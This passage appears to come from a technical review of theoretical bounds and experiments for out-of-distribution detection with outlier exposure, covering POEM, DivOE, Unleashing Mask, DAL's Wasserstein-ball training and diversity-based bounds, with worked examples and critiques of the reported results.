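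### OOD data closer than the outliers

The theorem measures the false positive rate on D_aux itself, so its model has no gap between D_aux and D_out. But researchers usually want boundary outliers because D_out may contain inputs closer to the ID data than most auxiliary outliers are.

In an appendix, Ming and colleagues let D_out be N(−μ + v, σ²I) for some shift v of length at most ||μ||/4. The shift reduces z by at most ||μ||/(4σ), which is 0.75 in the example. The worst-case false positive rate is then 4.9% with ordinary outliers and 17.8% with boundary outliers. The reduction is the same for every detector, so it cannot change which one is better. They also let the centres of the ID data and auxiliary outliers vary along the direction of μ. The boundary score then has no simple formula, and they expect a similar bound but do not prove one.

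The earlier example of detectors that accept everything from 0 up to some limit gives a better argument for boundary outliers. With auxiliary outliers only between 2 and 3, the detector with limit 1.9 accepted all OOD data between 1.5 and 1.8. More outliers from the same range would not rule out this detector, but a single outlier at 1.1, just outside the ID data, would. The new outlier helps because it lies in a region where the existing outliers do not constrain the detector, an effect that the Gaussian model cannot show.

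### The same bound in later papers

Two later papers adapt the theorem to methods that change the training data in other ways. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* introduces DivOE, a method for collections with too few boundary outliers. DivOE modifies existing outliers so that the network responds to them more as it does to ID data. In each batch, it changes the pixels of a share r of the outlier images in five small steps, each of which increases the outlier exposure penalty. No pixel may change by more than a fixed amount, usually 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The altered images still show the same content, but the network makes more confident predictions on them. The network then trains on both the altered and unaltered images as outliers.

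The theorem for DivOE replaces the distance ε in Ming and colleagues' theorem with α − τ(ε), where ε is now the strength of the change to the outliers. The constant α describes the outliers before the change, and τ(ε) describes how far the change moves them towards the boundary. Since τ generally increases with ε, a stronger change gives a better bound.

The improvement comes entirely from Assumption B.1, under which the altered outliers satisfy the tighter limit α − τ(ε). The rest of the proof repeats the earlier one. The paper supports the assumption with plots in which the altered outliers score more like ID data. These plots are evidence that the outliers move in the intended direction, but the calculation above shows that this can make an averaging detector worse. For example, moving all outliers from distance 3 to distance 1 raises its error from 0.8% to 2.3%.

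The assumption also bounds only the sum of f(x), while the lemma based on it requires a bound on the sum of |f(x)|. An outlier deep among the ID data has a strongly negative f(x), so it would easily satisfy the assumption despite being far from the boundary.

In *Unleashing Mask*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) apply the theorem to training without outliers. They noticed that a CIFAR-10 network detected OOD inputs best after about 60 of its 100 passes through the data, although its classification accuracy was still improving. They attribute the later decline to the network memorising atypical ID images. Their method makes a trained network forget such images by raising its training loss to a target level, which they estimate by switching off a small share of its weights. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the FPR95 of the energy score from 42.69% to 33.29%, while classification accuracy fell from 94.01%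 to 92.80%. Combined with outlier exposure, the method lowered FPR95 from 13.80% to 11.22%.

To use the theorem, Zhu and colleagues assume a "virtual" set of outliers from which the network could have learned to detect OOD inputs. They replace ε with |α − δ*| + ε, where δ* depends on the share of weights they switch off. A suitable share brings the virtual outliers closer to the boundary and improves the bound. As with DivOE, this is an assumption about the method that the proof does not establish. The experimental gains are real, but they cannot confirm where the virtual outliers lie, because those outliers do not exist.

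### Experiments with POEM

Ming and colleagues trained networks from scratch for 100 passes, with a reduced-size version of ImageNet as the auxiliary collection, and averaged FPR95 over six OOD test sets. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, POEM had an FPR95 of 15.14%, compared with 19.25% for the same energy loss with random outliers. Training on three times as many random outliers gave 19.19%, so POEM's advantage did not come from training on more images. POEM took 10.3 hours, compared with 5.0 hours for random outliers and 8.9 hours for three times as many.

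The comparison with greedy mining is less clear because the losses also differed. Greedy mining, tested as ATOM's selection rule without its adversarial training, had an FPR95 of 19.96%, no better than random outliers. It used a loss with an extra class for outliers, while POEM used an energy loss. When POEM used the extra-class loss too, its FPR95 was 17.11%. Better selection therefore accounts for roughly 3 of the 5 points between the two methods, and the energy loss for the other 2.

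On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 4.62% with random outliers and 2.54% with POEM. Halving the pool from which POEM selects outliers raised its FPR95 to 4.23%, removing most of the advantage. The POEM paper calls the method insensitive to pool size because AUROC fell only from 99.40% to 99.29%, but the change in FPR95 suggests otherwise. That change would make sense if useful boundary outliers were rare, as they are in the Gaussian model.

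Both later papers ran POEM again as a baseline. They started from an already trained classifier and fine-tuned it with outliers, instead of training from scratch. This table compares POEM with random outliers under the energy loss, giving FPR95 in percent:

| Experiment | ID data | Random outliers | POEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues, from scratch | CIFAR-10 | 4.62 | 2.54 |
| Ming and colleagues, from scratch | CIFAR-100 | 19.25 | 15.14 |
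| DivOE paper, fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 | 18.15 | 17.81 |
| DivOE paper, fine-tuning | CIFAR-100 | 27.86 | 26.50 |
| DivOE paper, fine-tuning | ImageNet | 66.94 | 67.81 |
| Zhu and colleagues, fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 | 18.79 | 18.50 |
| Zhu and colleagues, fine-tuning | CIFAR-100 | 37.90 | 38.10 |

With fine-tuning, the advantage nearly disappeared, possibly because brief fine-tuning gives POEM little time to refine its estimate of the boundary. The runs by Zhu and colleagues are also a weak test, because fine-tuning with the energy loss lowered the CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy from 74.86% to 57.85% with random outliers and to 56.18% with POEM. The DivOE experiments did not have this problem, and the difference was still less than 1.5 points on each dataset. Ordinary outlier exposure with random outliers did better than POEM in four of these five fine-tuning comparisons, by almost 6 points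 on ImageNet. The choice of loss seems to have mattered more in these comparisons than the choice of outliers.

### Moving half of the outliers, or all of them

The DivOE experiments test closeness to the boundary more directly, since they alter the same outliers to different degrees. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, ordinary outlier exposure gave an FPR95 of 27.67%. Moving half of the outliers towards the ID data lowered it to 24.80%, but moving all of them raised it to 43.18%. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, where FPR95 was 13.76% with ordinary outliers, 11.66% with half of them moved and 22.05% with all of them moved.

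The next table gives FPR95 on CIFAR-100 for different shares of altered outliers and different strengths of change:

| Share altered | Strength 0.01 | Strength 0.05 | Strength 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.6 | 23.5 | 24.8 |
| 25% | 26.2 | 24.2 | 25.4 |
| 50% | 29.1 | 24.8 | 24.9 |
| 100% | 30.5 | 43.2 | 49.7 |

At every strength, altering only a tenth of the outliers gave the best result. When the network trained on altered outliers alone, detection got steadily worse as strength increased, whereas the theorem's bound improves with strength. The authors suggest that very strong changes may destroy the content that makes an outlier informative. That could explain part of the decline, but the loss of ordinary outliers seems to be the larger problem, because at strength 0.125 the altered images still helped when they made up half of the outliers or fewer.

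Results on the individual test sets support this explanation. On photographs of textures, ordinary outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 54.31%, and altering half of the outliers at strength 0.05 lowered it to 33.56%. On cropped scene photographs from the LSUN dataset, which ordinary outlier exposure already detected well, the same change raised FPR95 from 4.84% to 12.50%. Altering all outliers raised it to 60.99%. A network trained only on outliers near its own boundary can apparently lose the ability to reject inputs that used to be easy. Whether boundary outliers are worth more therefore depends on D_out as well as on the learner.

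A further experiment shows that the direction of the change matters. It compared moving half of the outliers towards the ID data, changing them at random, and moving them away from the ID data. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 24.80%, 26.16% and 27.36% respectively, and random changes alone gave about half of the improvement over ordinary outliers. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 11.66%, 13.19% and 13.20%, compared with 13.76% for ordinary outliers, so most of the improvement required moving them towards the ID data. This is better evidence for boundary outliers than the theorem, because the original images and the share of altered ones are the same in all three cases.

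### Boundary outliers without a collection

More recent methods often create boundary outliers from the ID data itself. *BOOD* (2025) counts how many small adversarial steps the features of each ID example need to cross the classifier's decision boundary, then pushes those that need the fewest across it to serve as synthetic outliers. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also generates outliers close to the boundary. For graph data, the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) describes HGOE, which combines graphs from other datasets with synthetic outliers made from ID graphs and gives more weight to the informative ones.

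The boundary in *BOOD* is the classifier's decision boundary between ID classes, which differs from the boundary in POEM's theorem. An ID example that crosses it may only move from one ID class to another, as when a picture of a cat becomes slightly more like a dog. Such a point is useful as an outlier only if the region between the two classes contains few real ID inputs. Where the classes overlap, training on such points as outliers would teach the network to reject ambiguous but legitimate inputs.

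## Bounding the loss by the distance between auxiliary and true outliers

Suppose the auxiliary outliers lie between 2 and 3 on a line and the OOD data lie between 3.1 and 4.1. The density-ratio guarantee is useless here because the two ranges do not overlap. But the OOD data are close to the outliers, so a network whose output changes slowly with its input will produce similar outputs for both. Wang and colleagues use this idea to bound the OOD risk and to derive a training method, Distributional-Augmented OOD Learning (DAL), which trains on the worst distribution within a given distance of D_aux.

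### Wasserstein distance

The bound uses Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into another. Suppose an auxiliary outlier is equally likely to be 2 or 4, and an OOD input is equally likely to be 3 or 9. Moving the mass at 2 to 3 and the mass at 4 to 9 takes an average distance of (1 + 5)/2 = 3. Moving 2 to 9 and 4 to 3 takes (7 + 1)/2 = 4. Plans that split the mass fall between these values, so the Wasserstein distance is 3. In general,

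W(D, D′) = inf_π E[c(x, x′)],

where c(x, x′) is the distance between two inputs and π ranges over all ways of pairing inputs from D with inputs from D′. Wang and colleagues add up the absolute differences between coordinates to get c.

In the opening example, shifting every outlier by 1.1 produces the OOD distribution, so W = 1.1.

### The bound and the Lipschitz constant

The bound assumes that the outlier loss changes gradually. For a fixed classifier f, let loss(x) be the outlier loss at input x. This loss is Lipschitz with constant L if, for any inputs x and x′, loss(x) and loss(x′) differ by at most L times the distance c(x, x′). With L = 0.1, moving an input a distance of 5 changes its loss by at most 0.5.

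The best transport plan pairs each OOD input x with an auxiliary outlier x′. For every pair, loss(x) ≤ loss(x′) + L·c(x, x′). Averaging over the pairs gives

R_out(f) ≤ R_aux(f) + L·W(D_out, D_aux).

This is the only step that uses L. We can then multiply by the outlier weight λ (α in the DAL paper) and add R_in(f) to both sides. The rest of the proof accounts for training on n ID examples and m outliers instead of the full distributions. If f̂ minimises the ordinary outlier exposure objective on these samples, then with high probability

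R_in(f̂) + λR_out(f̂) ≤ min_f [R_in(f) + λR_aux(f)] + λL·W(D_out, D_aux) + O(1/√n) + O(1/√m).

The first term on the right is the lowest training risk the network could reach with unlimited data. The second, the gap term, comes from the difference between D_aux and D_out.

With λ = 1, L = 0.1 and W = 5, the gap term is 0.5. Wang and colleagues use the amount by which the 2018 penalty exceeds its minimum as their outlier loss. With ten classes and a threshold of 0.61, this loss is at least 0.57 for every accepted input. Even if every other term were zero, the bound would therefore allow a false positive rate of 0.5/0.57, or 88%.

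### Training on the worst distribution within a radius

DAL aims to shrink the gap term. The distributions within a Wasserstein distance ρ of D_aux form a Wasserstein ball. Let R_ρ(f) be the highest outlier risk of f on any distribution in this ball. DAL minimises R_in(f) + λR_ρ(f), which makes it a form of distributionally robust optimisation, or training against the worst distribution in a set.

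Theorem 3 of the DAL paper states that, with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−t), the resulting classifier satisfies

R_in(f̂) + λR_out(f̂) ≤ min_f [R_in(f) + λR_ρ(f)] + λL·max(W − ρ, 0) + ε(n, m, t),

where W is again the distance between D_out and D_aux and ε(n, m, t) is the sampling error from Theorem 2. With the numbers above and ρ = 3, the gap term falls from 0.5 to 0.2. It disappears once ρ reaches 5.

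The proof constructs a distribution between D_aux and D_out, here a mixture of 60% D_out and 40% D_aux. This mixture is at distance 0.6 × 5 = 3 from D_aux, so it lies in the ball and the risk of f̂ on it is at most R_ρ(f̂). The mixture is at distance 2 from D_out, so the risk on D_out can be at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 higher than on the mixture.

The same mixture also gives a bound that does not involve L. If the loss is never negative, the risk on the mixture is at least 0.6·R_out(f̂), so R_out(f̂) is at most R_ρ(f̂)/0.6. In general, R_out ≤ (W/ρ)·R_ρ for any ρ up to W.

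### The cost in training risk

The gap term shrinks, but the training risk grows because R_ρ(f) is larger than R_aux(f). Suppose the ID data are at 0, all auxiliary outliers are at 10 and all OOD data are at 5. Let the outlier loss fall linearly from 1 at 0 to 0 at 10, so that L = 0.1 and W = 5. Ordinary training has an outlier risk of 0 and a gap term of 0.5. With ρ = 3, one worst case moves every outlier from 10 to 7, where the loss is 0.3. The gap term falls to 0.2, so the bound is still 0.5.

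*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) proves that the worst risk in a ball exceeds the ordinary risk by at most Lρ, and by exactly Lρ if the loss keeps rising at its steepest rate far from the data. Apart from sampling error, the DAL bound is therefore never worse than the first bound for ρ up to W, but it may be no better.

It is better if the steepest part of the loss lies away from the outliers. Suppose the loss instead falls from 1 at 0 to 0 at 5 and stays at 0 beyond that. Then L = 0.2, and the first bound gives 0.2 × 5 = 1. The worst distribution in the ball has 30% of its mass at 0 and the rest at 10, so R_ρ = 0.3 and Theorem 3 gives 0.3 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. The bound without L gives 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, while the actual risk on the OOD data is 0.

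The 30% of mass at 0 lies on the ID data, where the classifier should be confident, and no choice of loss can avoid this conflict. The ball always contains a mixture with a share ρ/W(D_in, D_aux) of ID data, and if ρ is at least W(D_in, D_aux), it contains D_in itself. DAL then trains the network to be both confident and unconfident on the same inputs. A ball can cover D_out without also covering D_in only if D_out is closer to the auxiliary outliers than D_in is.

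A similar limit appears in robust training more generally. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that robustness on test data typically requires allowing for more perturbation during training, but that allowing for too much can hurt performance on ordinary data.

### Why the ball uses transport

Other forms of robust training define the ball by an f-divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two distributions through the ratio of their densities. A KL ball around a sample of 1,000 web images contains only distributions that reweight these images. If none of the images shows a house number, no distribution in the ball includes one. A Wasserstein ball can also contain distributions that include images outside the sample.

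Wang and colleagues reject f-divergences because, they say, all f-divergence balls have this limitation. The KL and chi-squared divergences do, but total variation distance, which is also an f-divergence, does not. A total-variation ball of radius 0.1 allows 10% of the probability to move anywhere, including onto the ID data. Total variation does not depend on how far the probability moves, so it cannot be used to express that D_out is probably near D_aux.

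### From distributions to single points

Searching over all distributions in a ball is impractical, so DAL uses a standard duality theorem. For m auxiliary outliers x₁, …, x_m, the highest risk in the ball around the sample equals

inf_{γ≥0} [γρ + (1/m) Σ_i φ_γ(x_i)], with φ_γ(x) = sup_{x′} [loss(x′) − γ·c(x′, x)].

γ is the penalty per unit of distance. For each outlier, the problem is now to find the point where the loss minus the penalty for moving there is largest, which replaces the search over distributions.

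In the example with the straight-line loss, the outliers are at 10 and ρ is 3. If γ is above 0.1, no move is worthwhile and the total is 3γ, which exceeds 0.3. If γ is below 0.1, the best move is all the way to 0 and the total is 3γ + 1 − 10γ = 1 − 7γ, which also exceeds 0.3. At γ = 0.1, both formulas give 0.3, the value found above.

DAL applies this to the network's embeddings, the features e(x) that enter its final layer. Wang and colleagues give two reasons: searching over the inputs themselves takes longer and easily gets stuck at poor solutions. For each training step, the algorithm

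1. draws a batch of ID examples and a batch of auxiliary outliers;
2. starts a perturbation p for each outlier as very small random noise;
3. changes p by gradient ascent, ten times by default, to increase the outlier loss at e(x) + p minus γ times the size of p;
4. raises γ if the average size of the perturbations exceeds ρ, and lowers it otherwise;
5. updates the network using the ID examples and the perturbed outliers.

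The change in γ is a step size β times the difference between the average perturbation and ρ. With β = 0.005 and ρ = 10, an average perturbation of 14 raises γ by 0.02. The algorithm also keeps γ between 0 and a fixed maximum. It therefore enforces the radius only gradually. Ten steps of gradient ascent also may not find the worst point.

### The sampling error

Theorem 2 bounds how far the trained classifier is from the best classifier for the same ball. With probability at least 1 − 4e^(−t), the excess in R_in + λR_ρ is at most

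ε(n, m, t) = b₀M·C/√n + 2M√(2t/n) + λb₁M′^(3/2)·C′/(ρ√m) + λb₂M′√(2t/m).

Here M and M′ are upper limits on the classification loss and the outlier loss. C and C′ measure the richness of the network class by integrating the square root of the logarithm of its covering number over a range of scales. The constants b₀, b₁ and b₂ have no stated values, so the theorem does not give an explicit sample size. For a probability of 95%, t is ln 80 ≈ 4.4.

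Halving ρ doubles the third term, and offsetting this takes four times as many outliers. The term grows without limit as ρ approaches 0, even though DAL then becomes ordinary outlier exposure, which doesn't have this problem. The growth comes from the proof, which allows γ to be as large as about 3M′/ρ.

A corollary in the paper's appendix removes the problem by assuming that the outlier loss is Lipschitz with constant L. The penalty per unit of distance then never needs to exceed L, because moving a point raises its loss by at most L per unit of distance. This replaces the factor M′/ρ with min(L, M′/ρ). With M′ = 1, L = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the factor is 0.1 instead of 100.

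The corollary's bound also depends explicitly on network size, because its ID term contains √(p/n), where p is the number of weights. For two million weights and the 50,000 CIFAR training images, this factor is about 6.3. Unless the other factors are very small, the bound is then larger than typical loss values.

### What distance leaves out

Suppose the ID data are at 0, the auxiliary outliers are at 5, and the detector rejects everything above 2.5. It catches OOD data at 1,000, which are 995 away from the auxiliary outliers, but misses OOD data at −5, which are only 10 away. The bound is correct in both cases because it is only an upper limit, but it is much lower for the data the detector misses.

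Training on a ball does not solve this. The ball would need a radius of ρ = 10 to reach −5, but at radius 5 it already contains the ID data. Smaller balls give no reason to reject −5 either. A second detector that accepts only inputs between −2.5 and 2.5 would catch both kinds of OOD data. For both detectors, the accepted point nearest the auxiliary outliers is 2.5. With ρ = 1, moving 40% of these outliers there gives both detectors a worst-case false positive rate of 40%, and their rates are equal at every other radius too. Since both also accept the same ID data, DAL's objective has the same value for both.

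Distance also does not show whether the OOD data lie closer to the ID data than the outliers do. Suppose the ID data, outliers and OOD data are one-dimensional Gaussians with standard deviation 1, and the ID data are centred at 0. The best threshold for separating equal amounts of ID data and outliers is halfway between their centres. If the outliers are centred at 4 and the OOD data at 8, the threshold is 2 and the false positive rate is about one in a billion. If those two centres are swapped, the threshold is 4 and the false positive rate is 50%, although the Wasserstein distance between the outliers and the OOD data is 4 in both cases.

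*RODEO* (2025) proves a related result for Gaussian data in several dimensions with small adversarial changes to the inputs. It assumes that the outliers are at least as far from the ID data as the test anomalies are, and that the angle between the directions to the outliers and to the anomalies is fixed. Under these assumptions, the error increases as the outliers move farther away. A bound that accounts for which detectors are available could separate such cases better than distance alone. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) uses a bound of this kind, based on disagreement between detectors.

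### Unknown distances and steep losses

To use either bound, one must know W(D_out, D_aux), which requires knowledge of the unseen OOD data. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) explicitly assumes that the user knows an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance between the training and test distributions. Wang and colleagues instead choose ρ using validation data separate from the training data. Validation can show how well a network detects held-out outliers, but not whether ρ exceeds the distance to a future D_out.

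W would be difficult to measure even with samples from both distributions. If two samples of a million points each are drawn uniformly from the same ten-dimensional unit cube, a point in one is typically more than 0.2 from the nearest point in the other. The Wasserstein distance estimated from these samples is therefore more than 0.2, although the true distance is zero.

A large Lipschitz constant can also make the bound too loose to be useful. Suppose changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-sized image by 0.03 can turn a uniform prediction into one with 99% confidence. The total change is about 92 and the loss rises from 0 to 3.82, so L is at least 0.041. If the best transport plan changes each value by 0.2 on average, W is about 614 and the gap term with λ = 1 is at least 25, more than six times the loss of the confident prediction.

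For the false positive rate itself, L is infinite, because the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the accepted region. A safety margin provides another way to use Wasserstein distance. Suppose a share a of the auxiliary outliers lies within a distance R of the accepted region. If the detector accepts an OOD input, then either the transport plan pairs it with one of these outliers or the two are at least R apart. By Markov's inequality, the second case has a probability of at most W/R, so

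false positive rate ≤ a + W/R.

With a = 2%, W = 5 and R = 100, the false positive rate is at most 7%, but this bound requires nearly all outliers to be at least 100 away from every accepted input.

The 2025 risk analysis likewise considers balls of an adjustable radius R around the data points. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) studies regions meant to contain a system's future path. When the distribution shifts, its guarantee has an extra term that depends on the same kind of ratio, the Wasserstein radius divided by the adversarial radius.

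### Inputs and embeddings

DAL moves embeddings, so Theorem 3 applies to the algorithm only if we measure W and L in the embedding space. This makes L much easier to bound. With ten classes and final-layer weights between −0.5 and 0.5, changing one feature by 1 changes the outlier loss by at most 0.9. Since c is the sum of the changes in the features, L is at most 0.9, whatever the size of the network before the final layer.

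The distance then depends on the network. If the network maps house numbers to nearly the same embeddings as ID images, D_out may be far from D_aux in the embedding space even if their images are similar. The embeddings also change during training, whereas Theorem 3 treats the space and the distance as fixed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem covers only augmentation in the embedding space and that the ball may not include the real OOD data.

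One experiment comes closer to the theorem by keeping the embeddings fixed and training only the final layer. On CIFAR-100, this gave an FPR95 of 43.37% for DAL and 50.09% for outlier exposure. Training the whole network lowered these to 29.68% and 43.14%. About half of the resulting gap between the methods therefore appeared only when the embeddings could change.

### The experiments of 2023

Wang and colleagues started from networks trained on CIFAR for 200 passes through the data. They then trained them with DAL for 50 more, using 80 Million Tiny Images as auxiliary outliers. Averaged over five OOD test sets, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 2.68% with DAL and 4.67% with outlier exposure. The difference on CIFAR-100 was larger but varied greatly between test sets:

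| OOD data, with CIFAR-100 as ID data | FPR95 with outlier exposure (%) | FPR95 with DAL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 46.73 | 19.35 |
| LSUN scenes | 16.30 | 16.05 |
| iSUN scenes | 47.97 | 26.05 |
| Textures | 50.39 | 37.60 |
| Places365 scenes | 54.30 | 49.35 |
| Average | 43.14 | 29.68 |

Much of the average difference came from longer training. The outlier exposure baseline ran for only 10 passes. With 50 passes, its FPR95 fell to 37.35% on CIFAR-100 and 3.07% on CIFAR-10. This cut DAL's advantage from 13.5 points to 7.7 on CIFAR-100, and to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10.

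Over five runs on CIFAR-100, the mean was 30.17% for DAL and 41.47% for outlier exposure, with standard deviations below one percentage point. The main table's figure for DAL is the best of its five runs, while the figure for outlier exposure is worse than any of its five runs.

DAL also helped with OOD data that resemble the ID data. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, DAL had an FPR95 of 25.45%, compared with 29.40% for outlier exposure and 35.11% for POEM. On ImageNet, the paper reports an average of 46.57% for DAL and 52.60% for outlier exposure, but the four outlier exposure results average 47.93%, so the improvement was about 1.4 points rather than 6.

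The search for worse outliers seems to help. Without search steps, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 36.47%, close to that of outlier exposure with the same number of passes. One step lowered it to 34.12% and ten steps to 30.38%. Using more than ten steps did not help further.

The effect of the radius is harder to reconcile with the theory. On CIFAR-10, with the default settings for γ, FPR95 changed little until ρ became very large:

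| Radius ρ | FPR95 on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.91 |
| 0.1 | 2.98 |
| 1 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 2.58 |
| 100 | 95.48 |

On CIFAR-100, one setting gave 30.8% to 31.8% for all radii ρ from 0.01 to 10, but 87.7% at 100. The failure at 100 fits the theory, because large perturbations can push the outliers into the region of the ID data. But a ball of radius 0.01 contains little beyond D_aux, so Theorem 3 gives no reason to expect almost the same benefit at 0.01 as at 10. Since the algorithm controls the radius only through gradual changes in γ, the embeddings may have moved much farther than ρ. In that case, the experiments show the benefit of perturbing outliers but do not test the effect of the radius.

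### Later tests and a related method

*AOE* retested DAL in 2026 on OpenOOD v1.5, a standard set of detection benchmarks. All methods used the same type of network and trained for 100 passes. The outliers for the CIFAR networks came from 597 classes of Tiny ImageNet, and those for ImageNet-200 from the other 800 ImageNet classes. The benchmark calls test data "near-OOD" if they resemble the ID data and "far-OOD" if they differ more strongly. The table gives FPR95 in percent:

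| ID data | OOD data | Outlier exposure | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 19.84 | 20.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 13.13 | 21.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 30.73 | 35.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 54.82 | 47.33 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 52.55 | 51.85 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 35.18 | 35.76 |

For the CIFAR networks, the near-OOD data include other Tiny ImageNet pictures, which should be close to the auxiliary outliers. The far-OOD data include handwritten digits and house numbers, which are very different. The theory therefore suggests that DAL helps more with far-OOD data. It did on CIFAR-100, where far-OOD FPR95 fell by 7.5 points, but on CIFAR-10 far-OOD FPR95 rose by 8.3 points. Classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also lower, at 92.95% compared with 94.63%. DAL was only a baseline in this study, so a more careful choice of ρ and its other settings might have improved the results. Even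 so, DAL's advantage in the 2023 experiments did not hold reliably with a different set of outliers.

*Beyond Empirical Support* (Sun and Liu, 2026) uses Sinkhorn transport, a smoothed form of optimal transport, to create outliers from ID data alone. Sinkhorn transport adds an entropy term to the transport objective, which favours plans that spread mass over many nearby points. In the dual problem, a weighted average of exponentials replaces the search for a single worst point.

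Their method scores a point z by how expensive it is to reach from the ID embeddings z₁, …, z_n:

E(z) = −ε·ln[(1/n) Σ_i exp(−d(z, z_i)/ε)],

where d is the transport cost between two points and ε controls the smoothing. With ID embeddings at 0 and 1, d the ordinary distance and ε = 1, the point 0.5 has a score of 0.5 and the point 3 has a score of 2.38. The method adds random noise to the ID embeddings with the highest scores. It keeps only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold and which still resemble their original class, then turns the highest-scoring one into an image or a time series.

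The threshold keeps the new outliers away from regions with many ID examples, a restriction that DAL's ball lacks. Sun and Liu prove that, with enough ID examples, the threshold selects the same outliers from a fixed set of candidates as it would with unlimited data. Their theorem does not bound the risk on an unknown D_out.

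## Whether more varied outliers give better guarantees

In the earlier example with ID data at 0 and auxiliary outliers at 5, two detectors fit the training data equally well, but only one of them rejected OOD data at −5. Adding outliers at −5 to the training data would rule out the detector that failed. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) derive a bound based on the idea that more varied outliers leave fewer bad detectors that fit the training data. They also propose diverseMix, which makes a limited collection of outliers more varied by blending pairs of its images.

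### The terms of the bound

The test inputs come from a mixture of D_in and D_out, and the training inputs from a mixture of D_in and D_aux. A detector's error is the share of a mixture that it classifies wrongly. Let H\*_aux be the set of detectors in the hypothesis class with the lowest possible error on the training mixture, and h\*_ood a detector with the lowest possible error on the test mixture. Theorem 1 of Yao and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over M training examples, every detector h satisfies

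test error(h) ≤ empirical error + reducible error + shift error + complexity + √(ln(1/δ)/(2M)) + β.

- The empirical error is the share of training examples that h gets wrong.
- The reducible error is ∫ |p_test(x) − p_train(x)|·|h(x) − h\*_aux(x)| dx, where h\*_aux is a member of H\*_aux. It measures how far h is from a best training detector, and it counts only inputs whose density differs between the two mixtures.
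- The shift error is the largest share of test inputs on which any member of H\*_aux disagrees with h\*_ood.
- The complexity is the Rademacher complexity of the hypothesis class.

The square root is the usual sampling term, about 0.4% for 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05. The constant β is four times the lowest possible test error, so it is 8% if the best detector misclassifies 2% of test inputs.

For example, suppose half of the test inputs are ID images, and textures, house numbers, street scenes, handwritten digits and medical scans make up a tenth each. The class contains the 32 detectors that accept every ID image and either accept or reject all images of each other kind. If the auxiliary outliers are all textures, 16 detectors fit the training data perfectly. The worst of them accepts the other four kinds, so the shift error is 40%. Adding street scenes to the outliers leaves eight detectors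 and reduces the shift error to 30%.

### The origin in domain adaptation

The shift error descends from domain adaptation, the study of classifiers trained on one distribution (the source) and used on another (the target). Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + sup |Pr_source(g ≠ g′) − Pr_target(g ≠ g′)| + λ,

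where the supremum is over all pairs of rules g and g′ in the class. Here λ is the combined error, on source and target, of the rule h\* for which that sum is smallest.

The proof compares h with h\*. The target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the share of target inputs on which the two disagree. That share is at most their disagreement on the source plus the supremum. Their disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

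*Domain Adaptation* (2009) uses a quantity more similar to the shift error. This is the average disagreement between the best source rule and the best target rule on the source distribution, which the paper assumes is small. Yao and colleagues instead measure disagreement on test data and take the worst case over all the best training detectors.

With only textures as outliers, the supremum in the bound by Ben-David and colleagues is also 40%, because two detectors that differ on the other four kinds never disagree on the training data but disagree on 40% of test inputs. The bounds differ when outliers are rare. Suppose house numbers make up 1% of the auxiliary outliers and all of the OOD data, and both mixtures are half ID. Two detectors that differ only on house numbers disagree on 0.5% of training inputs and 50% of test inputs, so the supremum is at least 49.5%. But the shift error is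 zero, because every detector in H\*_aux rejects house numbers.

But the difficulty remains, now in the reducible error. A detector whose only mistake is accepting house numbers has a training error of 0.5% and a reducible error of 49.5%. Yao and colleagues argue that training drives the reducible error towards zero. Here, that would require a training error far below 0.5%, which the density-ratio guarantee also requires.

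Ben-David and colleagues can estimate their supremum from unlabelled source and target samples if the class has finite VC dimension. Outlier exposure has no target sample, so it cannot estimate either the supremum or the shift error.

### More classes, fewer detectors

Yao and colleagues call one outlier set more diverse than another if it covers all the same semantic classes and at least one more. They argue that a detector with the lowest error on the more diverse set also has the lowest error on the less diverse one. The set of best detectors for the more diverse outliers, H\*_div, would then be contained in the corresponding set for the less diverse outliers, H\*_aux. The shift error is a maximum over the set of best detectors, so restricting that set cannot increase it. They conclude in Theorem 2 that the upper bound on the test error is no higher with the more diverse outliers.

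The inclusion can fail if the hypothesis class is limited. Suppose each detector accepts a single interval, and the ID data is spread evenly over two stretches, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. The auxiliary outliers and the OOD data both lie between 4 and 5, so a detector that accepts everything from 0 to 3 makes no errors. Suppose we then add a second class of outliers between 1.2 and 1.8, making up 60% of all outliers, and train on equal amounts of ID data and outliers. Accepting everything from 0 to 3 now has a training error of 30%, while accepting only one ID stretch has an error of 25%. The detectors with the lowest training error therefore reject half of the ID data. The shift error rises from 0 to 25%, and so does the real test error if half of the test inputs are ID.

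Yao and colleagues avoid such cases by considering ReLU networks of limited width and any depth, which can approximate every integrable function. But approximation only guarantees detectors that come arbitrarily close to the lowest error, so H\*_aux might be empty. Networks of unlimited depth can also reproduce any labelling of a finite sample of distinct inputs, so their Rademacher complexity is 1 and the bound on the test error exceeds 100%.

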